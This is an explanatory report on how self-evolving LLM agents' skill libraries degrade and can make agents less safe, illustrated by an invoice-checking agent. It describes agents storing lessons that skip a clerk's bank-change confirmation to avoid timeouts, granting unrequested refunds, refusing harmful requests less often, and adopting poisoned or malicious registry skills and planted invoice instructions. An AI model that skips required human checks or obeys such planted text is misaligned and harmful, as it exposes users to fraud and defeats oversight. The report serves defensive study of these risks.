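Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed ACE, the playbook system, to prevent context collapse. ACE stores lessons as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model draws lessons from the latest trajectories, and a second turns them into a few new items. Ordinary software then adds the items to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. No model rewrites the whole playbook, so one bad update can't shrink it from 18,000 tokens to 122.

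In its developers' tests, ACE raised an agent's average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.5% as it learned on the job, while Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 51.9%. ACE did worse without reliable feedback. When it learned on the job without the correct answers, accuracy at labelling figures in financial reports fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

ACE's later results were mixed. On ALFWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured a success rate of 54% with no library, 79% with ACE and 90% with raw trajectories in the prompt. On AppWorld, ACE did not help the same model. In a longer AppWorld run, ACE's score fell 50 points from its peak, the largest drop among the seven systems they tested, and they don't explain why. With Claude Sonnet 5, the drop was 10 points. Itemised edits protect old items from being overwritten but don't ensure that new items are correct.

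To find out which part of an update causes the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do after each puzzle. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

| What the model could do in an update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
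| Write no lessons and keep the solutions | 76.6% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging part. The table only partly supports this, because forbidding it added 6.8 points, about as much as the default's score varied from run to run. Hiding the earlier lessons added another 20 points, presumably because mistakes in them no longer influenced new ones. Hiding them isn't a practical remedy, though, because with batches of eight puzzles it no longer helped consistently, and the model wrote so many duplicates that they overflowed the context window.

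The "add and delete" row is the most useful for someone running a library. Adding and deleting entries beat rewriting them by about 21 points when the library was updated after every puzzle, and by 18 with batches of eight. Larger batches also helped. A model that could rewrite freely but updated only after every 32 puzzles reached 59.0%. All these versions beat the 38.6% that GPT-5.4 scored with no library, so even the distorted lessons had some value on these new puzzles.

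### Raw trajectories as evidence

When GPT-5.4 could choose between keeping solutions and merging them into lessons, it mostly kept the solutions, and it did no better than a version that couldn't write lessons. Showing an agent its past work may make lessons unnecessary, but this could depend on how the work is stored. The 76.6% in the last row of the table is for solutions stored as working code. With solutions described in ordinary language, the model scored 70.4%, about the same as with the best set of lessons.

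SkillFlow, where the agent revises its skills after each office task, produced the opposite result. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.1% of tasks with revised skills, 62.7% with no history, and 51.0% when Zhao and colleagues gave it the full history of earlier tasks instead of a skill library. The last figure comes from the main text; an appendix gives 47.4%.

The difference probably arises because the puzzle solutions were short and known to be correct, while the history of an office task is long and full of mistakes. SkillFlow also starts a new library after eight or nine tasks, so its skills never went through the dozens of rewrites that preceded the declines above. In either case, the wholesaler should keep its trajectories, because even if the agent may not need to read them while it works, whoever revises an entry needs them to check what happened.

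A simpler precaution is to warn the agent that its lessons may be wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used an automatic prompt optimiser on a damaged set of lessons, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the model to treat each lesson as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. This works for puzzles because the model can check the lessons against the examples it is given, but an invoice agent can't check a supplier's freight terms from the invoice.

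Zhao and colleagues also found that errors in a skill often carried over into later tasks. Nearly all of their 11 models could write a skill, but only some could recognise and repair a bad one. An agent therefore needs some signal that an entry is wrong.

### Skill-V's contracts

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, use past outcomes as that signal. Each skill in their library is a versioned contract,

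$$s = (\phi, p, \rho, \nu)$$

where $\phi$ describes what the skill is for and when it applies, $p$ is the procedure, $\rho$ is a checklist that software can apply to a trajectory, and $\nu$ records the version. Some statements in $\phi$ are protected, and every revision has to copy them exactly. If "for suppliers that bill freight separately" were protected, the agent could not have dropped it while tidying.

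Each item $j$ on the checklist has a weight $w_j$. With $m_j(\tau) = 1$ if trajectory $\tau$ satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, m_j(\tau)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where the sums run over the checklists of all skills that apply to the task. A trajectory passes if $q(\tau) \ge 0.7$ and it violates no item marked as hard. Suppose the freight skill is the only one that applies, and its checklist has a hard item with weight 1, "compared freight with the agreed rate", and two softer items with weight 0.5 each. A job that satisfies the hard item and one of the others scores $1.5/2 = 0.75$ and passes. The software looks only at actions and observations, so a check that the agent planned but never made doesn't count.

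Skill-V then compares the checklist's verdict with the outcome of the job:

| Checklist | Job | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Succeeded | The contract fits this case |
| Fail | Failed | The contract fits this case |
| Pass | Failed | The checklist is too lenient |
| Fail | Succeeded | The checklist is too strict |

A language model proposes a revision when there is a disagreement. For example, one household skill involved keeping count of the objects a task required. A trajectory passed the skill's checklist even though the agent had collected only one of two objects, so the revised checklist counts distinct objects. Another checklist treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck in a loop. A successful trajectory contained such a pair, so the revision raised the limit to three.

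### The rule against regression

Before accepting a revision, Skill-V applies the old and new checklists to stored trajectories and treats each verdict as a prediction of the outcome. A true positive (TP) is a success that passes, and a false negative (FN) is a success that fails. A false positive (FP) is a failed job that passes, and a true negative (TN) is a failed job that fails the checklist too. For $N$ trajectories, Ma and colleagues compute the disagreement rate, the false-negative rate and the balanced accuracy:

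$$\text{Disc} = \frac{FP+FN}{N}, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The new checklist $\rho'$ must do at least as well as the old one on all of them:

$$\text{Disc}(\rho') \le \text{Disc}(\rho), \quad \text{FNR}(\rho') \le \text{FNR}(\rho), \quad \text{BAcc}(\rho') \ge \text{BAcc}(\rho)$$

If the revision changes a hard item, at least one of these measures must improve.

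Suppose the wholesaler has 20 stored jobs that involve freight, of which 14 succeeded and six failed, and the agent proposes a stricter checklist.

| | Current checklist | Proposed checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jobs that pass | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Failed jobs that pass | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Disc | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| FNR | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| BAcc | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The new checklist makes fewer mistakes overall, but Skill-V keeps the old one because one more successful trajectory fails the new one. This rule only prevents a checklist from getting worse, so a poor one can survive. After the change to the loop skill, two thirds of the successful trajectories in its evidence still failed the checklist.

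The gate can also miss distortion because it applies the new checklist to old trajectories without running the agent on the new instructions. If a revision also changes the procedure, the old trajectories can't show how an agent would behave under the new one. A revision can also narrow the conditions under which a skill applies, which may improve its scores by leaving out the difficult cases.

### What Skill-V's results support

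Skill-V completed 95.3% of tasks on ALFWorld and 85.9% on WebShop. These rates match 61 of 64 tasks and 110 of 128. The validation batches contained 64 and 128 tasks, so each rate probably comes from a single batch. With so few tasks, the true ALFWorld rate could be from about 87% to 98%.

The library accounts for only part of the improvement, because Ma and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model that used it. With its trained weights held fixed, the model scored 78.6% on ALFWorld with no skills, 89.0% with the starting library and 95.3% with the final one. Changes to the library thus added about six points. Most of those points could come from new skills, because the library grew from 55 entries to 205 while Skill-V accepted only ten revisions.

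When Ma and colleagues removed the evidence gate, success on ALFWorld fell by 20 points to 75.0%. Without the gate, Skill-V accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one of the three measures worse. It is plausible that removing the gate lowers success, but nine bad revisions seem too few to explain a loss that large. The researchers appear to have retrained the model for this comparison and report no repeat runs, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between training runs.

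New skills don't go through this gate, so they guide the agent without the tests that a library would normally require before admission. After a failure, a language model drafts a skill from the last few steps, and the agent can use it immediately, while the skill's checklist $\rho$ is still empty. Skill-V fills in the checklist later, once it has suitable trajectories.

The contracts also don't show that a skill caused a success. Suppose every agent that exports all the lines of an invoice reconciles it correctly. A checklist with the item "exported all lines" would then predict the outcome perfectly, even if agents exported all the lines just as often without the skill. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an outcome belongs to the whole trajectory and can't be credited to one skill.

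### Revising an entry in practice

The wholesaler can avoid much of this damage by keeping the unedited trajectories behind each entry and working from them whenever it revises the entry. The model that updates the freight lesson should read the current wording, the clerk's notes and the jobs that led to the lesson. If the jobs don't all fit in the context window, the model needs at least one for each condition in the entry.

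Before revising an entry, an agent should wait for a batch of similar cases, perhaps twenty or thirty invoices of one type. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps separate playbooks for different families of tasks and requires evidence from several families before a rule applies to all of them. If a correction is urgent, the agent can test it without waiting for a batch, add it as a separate entry, and merge it with the rest later.

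Each rewrite then has to pass a comparison with the old text. For every condition or exception the rewrite drops, the model should cite a trajectory that shows it was wrong or unnecessary. The merged lesson about freight and deposits would fail, because no job had shown that other suppliers' freight could be left out. A different model or a person should make the comparison, and the old version should stay available in case the new one fails.

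Finally, the agent has to work through old cases with the new version. A random sample can easily miss the cases that matter. If 3% of invoices have separate freight, the chance that twenty random invoices include even one is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

so more than half of such tests would say nothing about the freight rule. The wholesaler should instead pick the jobs that gave rise to each condition and add a few ordinary invoices to catch side effects. One of the freight cases should contain an overcharge, such as the bill for €400 instead of €40.

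These cases also need upkeep. Ma and colleagues note that old trajectories can make the gate unreliable when an environment's rules change. If the wholesaler raises its threshold from €5 to €10, the answer on file for an old invoice with a €7 difference becomes wrong. Unless someone corrects it, the test will reject a revision that follows the new rule in favor of one that doesn't.

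## How a changing library can make an agent less safe

An entry can be accurate, up to date and useful by every test described so far and still make the agent less safe. Sometimes this is unintended, because the agent stores whatever helped it succeed, and some of those lessons lead it to skip checks or refuse less often. In other cases someone else supplies the entry through a public registry, a shared library, or text that the agent reads during a job and then stores.

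### A lesson that skips a check

Suppose the wholesaler requires the agent to wait for the clerk's confirmation whenever the bank account on an invoice differs from the one on file. Ten of the week's 200 invoices need this. For four of them the confirmation arrives after the job's time limit, so the harness records a failure, and the agent completes 98% of its jobs. One afternoon it marks such an invoice as matched without waiting. The change of bank was genuine, the job counts as a success, and the agent stores a lesson:

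> Suppliers sometimes change banks. Accept the new account and mark the invoice as matched. Waiting for confirmation makes the job time out.

The completion rate rises to 100%. If one change of account in 500 is an attempt at fraud, an agent following the lesson will eventually send money to a criminal. The usual tests will probably miss this because frauds, like the rare freight invoices, are so uncommon that a random sample of fifty past changes would include one only about 10% of the time. Pruning would also keep the entry, because its score is excellent.

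### The misevolution study

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of change *misevolution*, meaning that an agent's self-improvement takes an unintended course and leads to harm. They looked for it in several parts of an agent, including its memory and the tools it makes, which together correspond to a library.

Shao and colleagues' first memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its own trajectories, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B as the model. The agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and was then asked for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its context window. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of requests made with the strategies were neither refused nor successful.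 The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, which had not rewarded harmful work.

In the second experiment, Shao and colleagues tested shortcuts with 40 cases they wrote in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case paired a new request with a history of past actions and their ratings. In the customer service cases, refunds had earned high ratings, and agents began to offer refunds nobody had asked for. In a medical case, the agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases when they had the history, and in none when they didn't.

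The researchers wrote these histories to contain a tempting pattern, so the 71.8% measures how agents act with such a library, not how often libraries develop that pattern. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service suggests how this could happen. The agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, then collapsed shortly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each check used only ten test requests, so the simulation illustrates how abrupt the change can be but doesn't give a reliable rate.

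Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The agent could write a tool for the first, harmless task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of attempts at the second task were unsafe. GPT-4o did worst, at over 76%, which is the figure quoted in the paper's introduction. About half of the unsafe attempts used a faulty tool, and the rest used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

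*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the 40-case design, with ten cases in each field, on eleven models from 2025. The unsafe rate averaged 12.5% without the histories and 66.4% with them. In customer service, the rate for ten of the models rose from 0 or 10% to at least 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any field, with or without a history, so the effect isn't inevitable. The sales cases are weaker evidence because the other ten models acted unsafely in 40 to 80% of them without a history, whereas Shao and colleagues had found no unsafe actions under that condition.

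The repeat also reports that tool reuse caused no unsafe outcomes before the agents had built up tools, compared with 24 to 56% afterwards. The zero baseline means little because the measure counts only cases where the agent reuses a stored tool.

As a simple remedy, Shao and colleagues told the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The unsafe rate in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the 2026 repeat, a similar reminder lowered the average from 66.4% to 53.2%, but two models did worse in sales.

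### Harmless practice and weaker refusals

Later work supports the finding that harmless experience weakens refusals. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models learn from ordinary web and household tasks and then gave them harmful requests. After this learning, every model carried out more of the harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On one web benchmark, the share carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

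A longer prompt could have distracted the models from their safety instructions, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with the extra instructions and 51% in the matching run with experience, so the content of the entries matters. In the cases the researchers read that had turned from safe to unsafe, most of the entries involved described how to carry out a task and gave no reason to stop. The rate also rose as the agent retrieved more entries at once, even though each entry was harmless.

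In Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, five small models attempted the same requests with and without harmless skills. The skills raised accuracy on ordinary tasks by 10.3 percentage points, but they also raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action by the same amount, from about 43% to 53%. Skills written by experts had a similar effect, so the problem isn't limited to skills that agents write. With randomly chosen skills, the rate was 43.4%, about the same as without skills. The increase came from skills that fitted the request, so better retrieval can make the problem worse.

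Some of the increase may come from agents becoming more competent. An agent that is unable to carry out a harmful request looks safe until it gains a skill that lets it do so. In the household tests, Zhao and colleagues found that between 18 and 39% of the newly unsafe cases arose mainly because the stored experience corrected formatting errors that had previously made the agent fail. But competence doesn't explain the cases in which an agent that used to recognise a danger and refuse now goes ahead.

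Zhang and colleagues then improved the skills over 100 steps, using feedback from harmless tasks only. Ordinary accuracy rose by another 9.6 points and the unsafe rate by another 4.9 points. For one model, they also replaced the skills with the raw trajectories they were distilled from. On the household benchmark, the unsafe rate was 86.7% with the skills and 70.7% with the trajectories. Distillation makes a procedure easier to follow, apparently for harmful requests as well.

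One remedy is to store refusals along with successes. Zhao and colleagues found that this limited the rise in harm, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. An invoice agent with many stored refusals might send every unusual invoice to the clerk and so be of little use.

### When the practice itself is harmful

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would later do harm on an ordinary request, whereas the studies above tested what an agent does when someone requests harm. The researchers tried 21 combinations of four agents and various skill-writing methods, all with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through nine malicious and nine harmless tasks. The researchers then cleared everything except the library and gave the agent three ordinary tasks.

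The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. It retrieved such a skill during the final tasks in 19 and did harm in 15. On average, 13.1% of the final tasks ended in harm, but this share fell to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones. Harmless practice thus makes an agent easier to misuse but seldom makes its ordinary work harmful. A library that has recorded harmful successes also makes the agent easier to misuse, and it makes ordinary work harmful more often.

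At the wholesaler, such a success might start when a dishonest employee asks the agent to approve an invoice from a company he owns. If the agent approves it and saves what it did as its procedure for new suppliers, another employee's innocent request can later lead to the same result.

### Entries from outside

Public registries, also called skill hubs, let anyone publish skill packages for others to install. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) defines a malicious skill as one designed to cause harmful or unauthorised actions, such as sending out private data. The harmful part can be in the code the skill runs or in the text the agent reads.

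Estimates of how common such skills are depend on what researchers count and where. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and looked for security flaws of any kind. It excluded skills whose repositories had disappeared, which probably removed some malicious ones. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counted only skills its researchers confirmed as malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) classified listings on two marketplaces. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites an early audit by the security firm Koi of ClawHub, the main registry for the agent OpenClaw. The 26.1% in the first row comes from a summary in *SkillProbe* (2026).

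| Study | What it counted | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | At least one security flaw | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Koi's audit | Malicious | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| *Beyond Maliciousness* | Malicious | 6,309 | 3.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Confirmed malicious | 98,380 | 0.16% |

Even for one registry, the figures vary widely. Jiang and colleagues put ClawHub's "malicious-skill rate" at 36.8%, and *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) cites reports of up to 47%, though that includes skills with security issues of any kind. At the low end, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand and treats this as a minimum, because the researchers had no time to review everything their scanner flagged. The rate also depends on the sample. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, ClawHub's rate fell from 6.3% to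 3.6% when the researchers added listings selected by number of downloads.

If the wholesaler installed twenty skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 3% at the lowest rate in the table and 49% at a rate of 3.3%. Choosing popular skills offers little protection, because attackers can fake popularity. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in early 2026 in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, and the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank them above legitimate ones.

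Risky skills without malicious intent outnumber malicious ones. *Beyond Maliciousness* found about four times as many such listings, including some that gave the agent more authority than its task required. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) collected 263 of these risky but non-malicious skills from public marketplaces, with dangers that appear only when an agent runs them. *HarmfulSkillBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, studies a different hazard, skills that work as described but serve a harmful purpose, such as fraud or invading someone's privacy. A search for hidden code would pass many of these because they contain none.

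An outsider can also get an entry into the library without publishing anything. Suppose a forged invoice includes a note saying that changes to this supplier's bank details need no confirmation. The agent should treat the note as a claim by an unknown sender. If the agent stores it as a fact about the supplier, the forger has added a rule to the wholesaler's library. *ClawSafety* (2026) tests personal agents in 120 scenarios where the text they work with contains hostile instructions. It argues that safety depends on the whole deployment, including the harness, tools and workflow, so a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still be unsafe as an agent. It also warns that a good score on its scenarios doesn't certify an agent as safe.

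### One entry, many tasks

If the agent skips the confirmation for one changed account, the chance of paying a fraudster is 0.2%. With the lesson in its library, it skips about 520 confirmations a year, and the chance of at least one fraud rises to

$$1 - 0.998^{520} \approx 0.65$$

If ten branches of the same size share the library, they should expect about ten frauds a year from that one lesson.

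Mao and colleagues measured how quickly such an entry takes effect. In two combinations they studied more closely, the rate of harm in the final tasks was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after the first three and 41.3% after all nine, so most of the increase came from the first three. These two combinations were untypical in starting at 16.0%, since the average after harmless practice was 1.5%. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates barely changed the result, so the wholesaler can't rely on good experience to offset bad.

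The delay between storing an entry and using it also hides the cause of any harm. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested attacks in which one session alters a skill and the harm appears only when a later session reuses it. The attacks succeeded in up to 69.3% of cases, and agents refused even less often than when the harm followed immediately. Many of the failures happened only because the agent never opened the skill.

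An entry can also spread without being shared. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent may use a malicious community skill as a template when it writes its own skills. The copies then carry the agent's name and, like the copies of the €5 mistake, remain when someone deletes the original.

### What the defences catch

The table lists the main defences and their measured effects. The scanning figures come from *SkillSentry* (2026), which compares existing scanners with its own method of running a skill in a decoy environment. The figures for outside code come from Shao and colleagues, those for stored skills from Mao and colleagues, and those for checking actions from Zhang and colleagues' study of harmless skills.

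| Defence | Measured effect | Misses and costs |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scans the skill | Finds 97% of harmful skills | Flags 54% of harmless ones |
| The skill runs in a decoy environment | Finds 96%, with few false alarms | Its developers' own test |
| The agent must assess outside code before adopting it | Refusals of malicious projects rise from 7% to 69% | Still adopts three in ten |
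| A critic cuts unsafe steps before storage | Part of a system that halves the share of unsafe skills, from 37% to 19% | Nearly one skill in five is still unsafe |
| The library retires skills linked to harm | Unsafe retrieval falls from 17% to 9% | Completed tasks fall from 61% to 41% |
| A checker approves each action | Unsafe actions fall from 87% to 44%, 31% to 7% and 66% to 20% on three benchmarks | Accuracy falls by 3 to 8 points |
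| Least privilege | No separate measurement | Harm within the agent's permissions |

In a registry of 1,000 skills, 33 of them malicious, the scanner in the first row would find 32 of the malicious skills but also flag about 519 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its warnings would be right. Scanners also miss some kinds of problems. *SkillScreen* (2026) examines a skill's text and sends suspicious skills to a person, so it can't find harm that exists only in the bundled code. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) looked at 29,257 skills that every scanner had rated clean and found 705, including 506 from one publisher, that told agents to take actions many operators forbid without supervision. Those 705 skills weren't necessarily malicious, but they show that the wholesaler can't assume a skill is acceptable because its scan was clean.

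The effect of a warning about outside code depends heavily on the model. In the 2026 repeat, a warning cut adoption of malicious projects from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi K2. All the projects in this test were malicious, so the results don't show how many harmless ones the warning would make an agent reject.

On 150 final tasks, Mao and colleagues' system, SafeEvolve, had two fewer harmful outcomes when it retired skills than when it didn't, but it completed 30 fewer tasks (see table). A gentler version, which moves doubtful skills into a reversible quarantine and tests repairs on harmless work, had eight harmful outcomes and completed 78 tasks. SecureClaw, an existing tool that hardens an agent's set-up with fixed rules, did slightly better, with seven harmful outcomes and 90 completed tasks. But it left many more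 unsafe skills available, and these could do harm if someone later relaxed the rules.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its job needs. If the invoice agent's account can't change a supplier's bank details, no library entry can make it do so. The agent can still mark a false invoice as matched, because its job requires permission to match invoices. Checking each action comes closest to preventing this, since the check covers the request, the history and the proposed step together. In the tests, checking removed most of the risk that skills added, but on the household benchmark the agent still acted unsafely on 44% of harmful requests.

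An admission test for safety has to measure something other than task performance. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that evidence of capability isn't evidence of safety. The wholesaler could keep a fixed set of jobs on which the agent should stop or refuse, such as invoices with changed accounts, and run them with and without each new entry. The set also needs similar jobs that the agent should complete, so that the test detects entries that make it refuse everything. Twenty jobs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of 14%, so a small set will detect a lesson that makes the agent skip confirmation every time but may miss one that makes it do so occasionally.

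### Reading the library

Supporters of libraries can reply that a person can read the lesson about bank accounts and delete it, which nobody can do with trained weights. There is some evidence for this. In the original 40 cases, unsafe behaviour disappeared when Shao and colleagues removed the histories. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded much less often without the evolved memory. By contrast, when Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a small model that had become less safe by training itself, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started. This was one model, tested on different tasks, but it supports the idea that changes to a library are easier to undo than changes to weights.

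Removing every entry also removes the benefit, though, and removing only the bad ones requires someone to recognise them. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer. The average ratings ranged from 3.0 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, so many of the steps would look routine. The skills that weakened refusals in the study by Zhang and colleagues are even harder to recognise, because each is harmless. A reviewer would be right to approve them, and the effect shows only when someone tests the agent.

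A reviewer also can't see what the library has lost. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that systems tend to keep memories that led to success, whether or not they were safe. It also notes that once a safety lesson is gone, later versions hold no record of it. If a tidying pass deletes "wait for the clerk when the account has changed", a reviewer may find that every remaining entry is correct. That rule therefore belongs in the harness, like the €5 limit.

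## Recording, reviewing and undoing changes

A reviewer who has only the current text of a library can't tell what it contained last month or why it changed. Suppose the wholesaler finds that its agent approved an invoice with €400 of freight when the agreed rate was €40. An auditor needs to know which version of the library the agent used, which entries it read, who or what changed those entries, on what evidence, and which other entries depend on them. If nobody recorded this at the time, the wholesaler usually can't reconstruct the information.

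### What a test result covers

A test result applies only to the model, library version and harness tested. Say the agent handles 95% of a set of past invoices correctly in March, with version 310 of the library. If it makes 40 changes to the library in an eight-hour day, each version lasts twelve minutes on average. After five working days, the agent has the same model and name, but its library is 200 changes past the tested version.

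A skill library can raise or lower an agent's score. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It scored 51.1% without skills and 58.9% with a frozen library drawn from work on a related benchmark. On the 731 software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the same model scored 47.6% without skills and 44.2% with a different library of 10,000 curated public skills. The drop amounts to 25 tasks, and the model attempted each task only once, so chance may account for part of it.

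An overall score can also stay almost level while the agent gets worse at one kind of work. With the curated library, GPT-5.5's overall score on Terminal-Bench fell from 79.8% to 78.1%. Its score on medium tasks rose from 83.0% to 85.3%, but its score on the 30 hard tasks fell from 72.1% to 62.1%. A wholesaler that reports a pass rate should therefore name the model, harness and library version, and give separate figures for the kinds of job that matter.

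### A usable change record

Git and similar programs record who edited a file and when, but Li points out that they don't record which trajectory or test justified accepting the change. Li's survey therefore adds three fields to the four-part definition of a skill: how to edit it, how to check it, and which version replaced which.

The freight lesson, which a merge and a later tidying pass reduced to "Compare goods only. Ignore freight and deposits", shows why this matters. Here is a record for the tidying pass:

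| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry and version | `compare-goods`, version 2 |
| Fingerprint of the text | `9f2c…` |
| Library version | 412 (previously 411) |
| Replaces | `compare-goods` version 1, a merge of `freight-terms` 1 and `pallet-deposits` 1 |
| What changed | Dropped "Check freight against the agreed rate" |
| Proposed by | Nightly tidying pass, with the model and prompt version |
| Evidence | The text of version 1; no jobs |
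| Tests | 20 random past invoices, 19 passed before and after; none had separate freight |
| Approved by | Automatic rule: the pass rate did not fall |
| Used by | `check-carrier-bill` calls it; `reconcile-credit-note` copies its wording |
| Can lead to | Marking an invoice as matched |
| In use | All jobs since 14 May |

The evidence row alone should have stopped this change, and the test row explains why the automatic rule let it through.

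Real libraries tend to include the metadata fields that are easier to fill in. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) documents 163 skills for research agents. All of them have a version number and 159 list an author, but only 100 list the tools they are expected to use. That list is optional, and it doesn't restrict tool use unless the harness enforces it.

The wholesaler also needs a record of each job, with the model, the library version, the entries the agent saw and the actions it took. The agent may have seen an entry's full text, only its description, or a passage that the harness cut off at a length limit, and the record should show which. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a recorder that sits between the harness and the model and copies each request, including text that the harness inserts but doesn't save in its own history.

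### Tracing the failure and undoing the merge

The job record for the overcharged invoice of 3 June shows that the agent used library version 436 and opened `compare-goods` version 2. The change record for that version shows that the tidying pass removed the rate check. The earlier merge record shows that the merge had already dropped the condition "for suppliers that bill freight separately". That record leads back to `freight-terms` version 1 and the jobs it came from. The wholesaler can now rerun the invoice on a copy of the portal, once with the old text and once with the new. If the agent checks the rate with the old text but not with the new, the entry is the likely cause.

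Restoring the whole library to version 410, before the merge, would bring back the right wording. It would also discard every later change, including, say, a repair for a renamed export button. A selective undo takes more steps:

1. Block `compare-goods` and send invoices with separate freight to the clerk for now.
2. Publish `freight-terms` and `pallet-deposits` again, with their old text, as new versions.
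3. Change `check-carrier-bill`, which calls the blocked entry by name, so that it uses the restored ones.
4. Withdraw `reconcile-credit-note`, which contains a copy of the faulty wording, and rewrite it from its own past jobs.
5. Test the resulting library on the original freight and deposit cases, an overcharged invoice and some ordinary ones.
6. List the jobs that used the merged entry or the copy, and have the clerk check them.

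The last step is easy to forget, but repairing the library doesn't recover money the wholesaler has already paid. If the faulty entry was in the library for eight weeks, the agent processed about 1,600 invoices in that time. About 3% of them, or 48, had separate freight, and the job records show which of those the agent handled using the faulty entry.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on links that someone recorded earlier. Li notes that this makes it risky to remove an entry from a library with dependencies. Software can find a call by searching for the entry's name, but a copied sentence doesn't include that name, so the link is lost unless the system records what the writer of the new entry was reading.

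Some systems undo changes automatically. According to Li, a system called PSN reverts a restructuring if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. With one run per task, a single new failure would trigger a reversal. An agent that normally passes 90% of its tasks will fail at least one of three about 27% of the time, so the rule would undo many harmless changes. It would also usually miss the freight error, because few invoices have separate freight.

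### Pinning, logs and signatures

*Pinning* means that the harness loads a specified version of an entry or library and ignores newer ones until someone changes the setting. This makes tests repeatable and prevents an outside publisher from suddenly changing the agent's behaviour. The pin should refer to a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the exact text, because a publisher can alter a file without changing its version number. Pinning also delays repairs, so the wholesaler has to keep checking whether pinned entries are out of date.

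An *append-only log* accepts new records but no edits or deletions. If someone reverses a change, the reversal becomes another record, and the mistake stays visible. To make tampering detectable, the software can chain the records together. With $r_n$ for the $n$th record and $H$ for the hash function, it stores

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

Altering record 50 changes $h_{50}$ and every hash after it. Someone with full control of the log could recompute all of these hashes, so the wholesaler should send the latest one somewhere else each day, for instance to its outside accountant. The log will also contain invoices and bank details, so the wholesaler should restrict access to it and set a rule for when to delete them.

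*Signing* links an entry to its publisher. The publisher's software computes a signature from the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed exactly this text, but the entry may still be faulty or malicious. If the agent holds the key, the signature on "Ignore freight and deposits" proves only that the entry came from the agent's account.

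### Staged release in practice

In a staged release, a new library version first handles a small share of the work. The wholesaler might run it on past invoices, use it for one in ten current invoices for a week, and then switch over completely. The previous version stays available, so going back means changing one setting. Each job should finish on the version it started with, or its record will cover a mixture of versions that nobody tested.

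The wholesaler should choose the invoices for this stage so that each changed entry is used at least once, because a random tenth of invoices may include none with separate freight.

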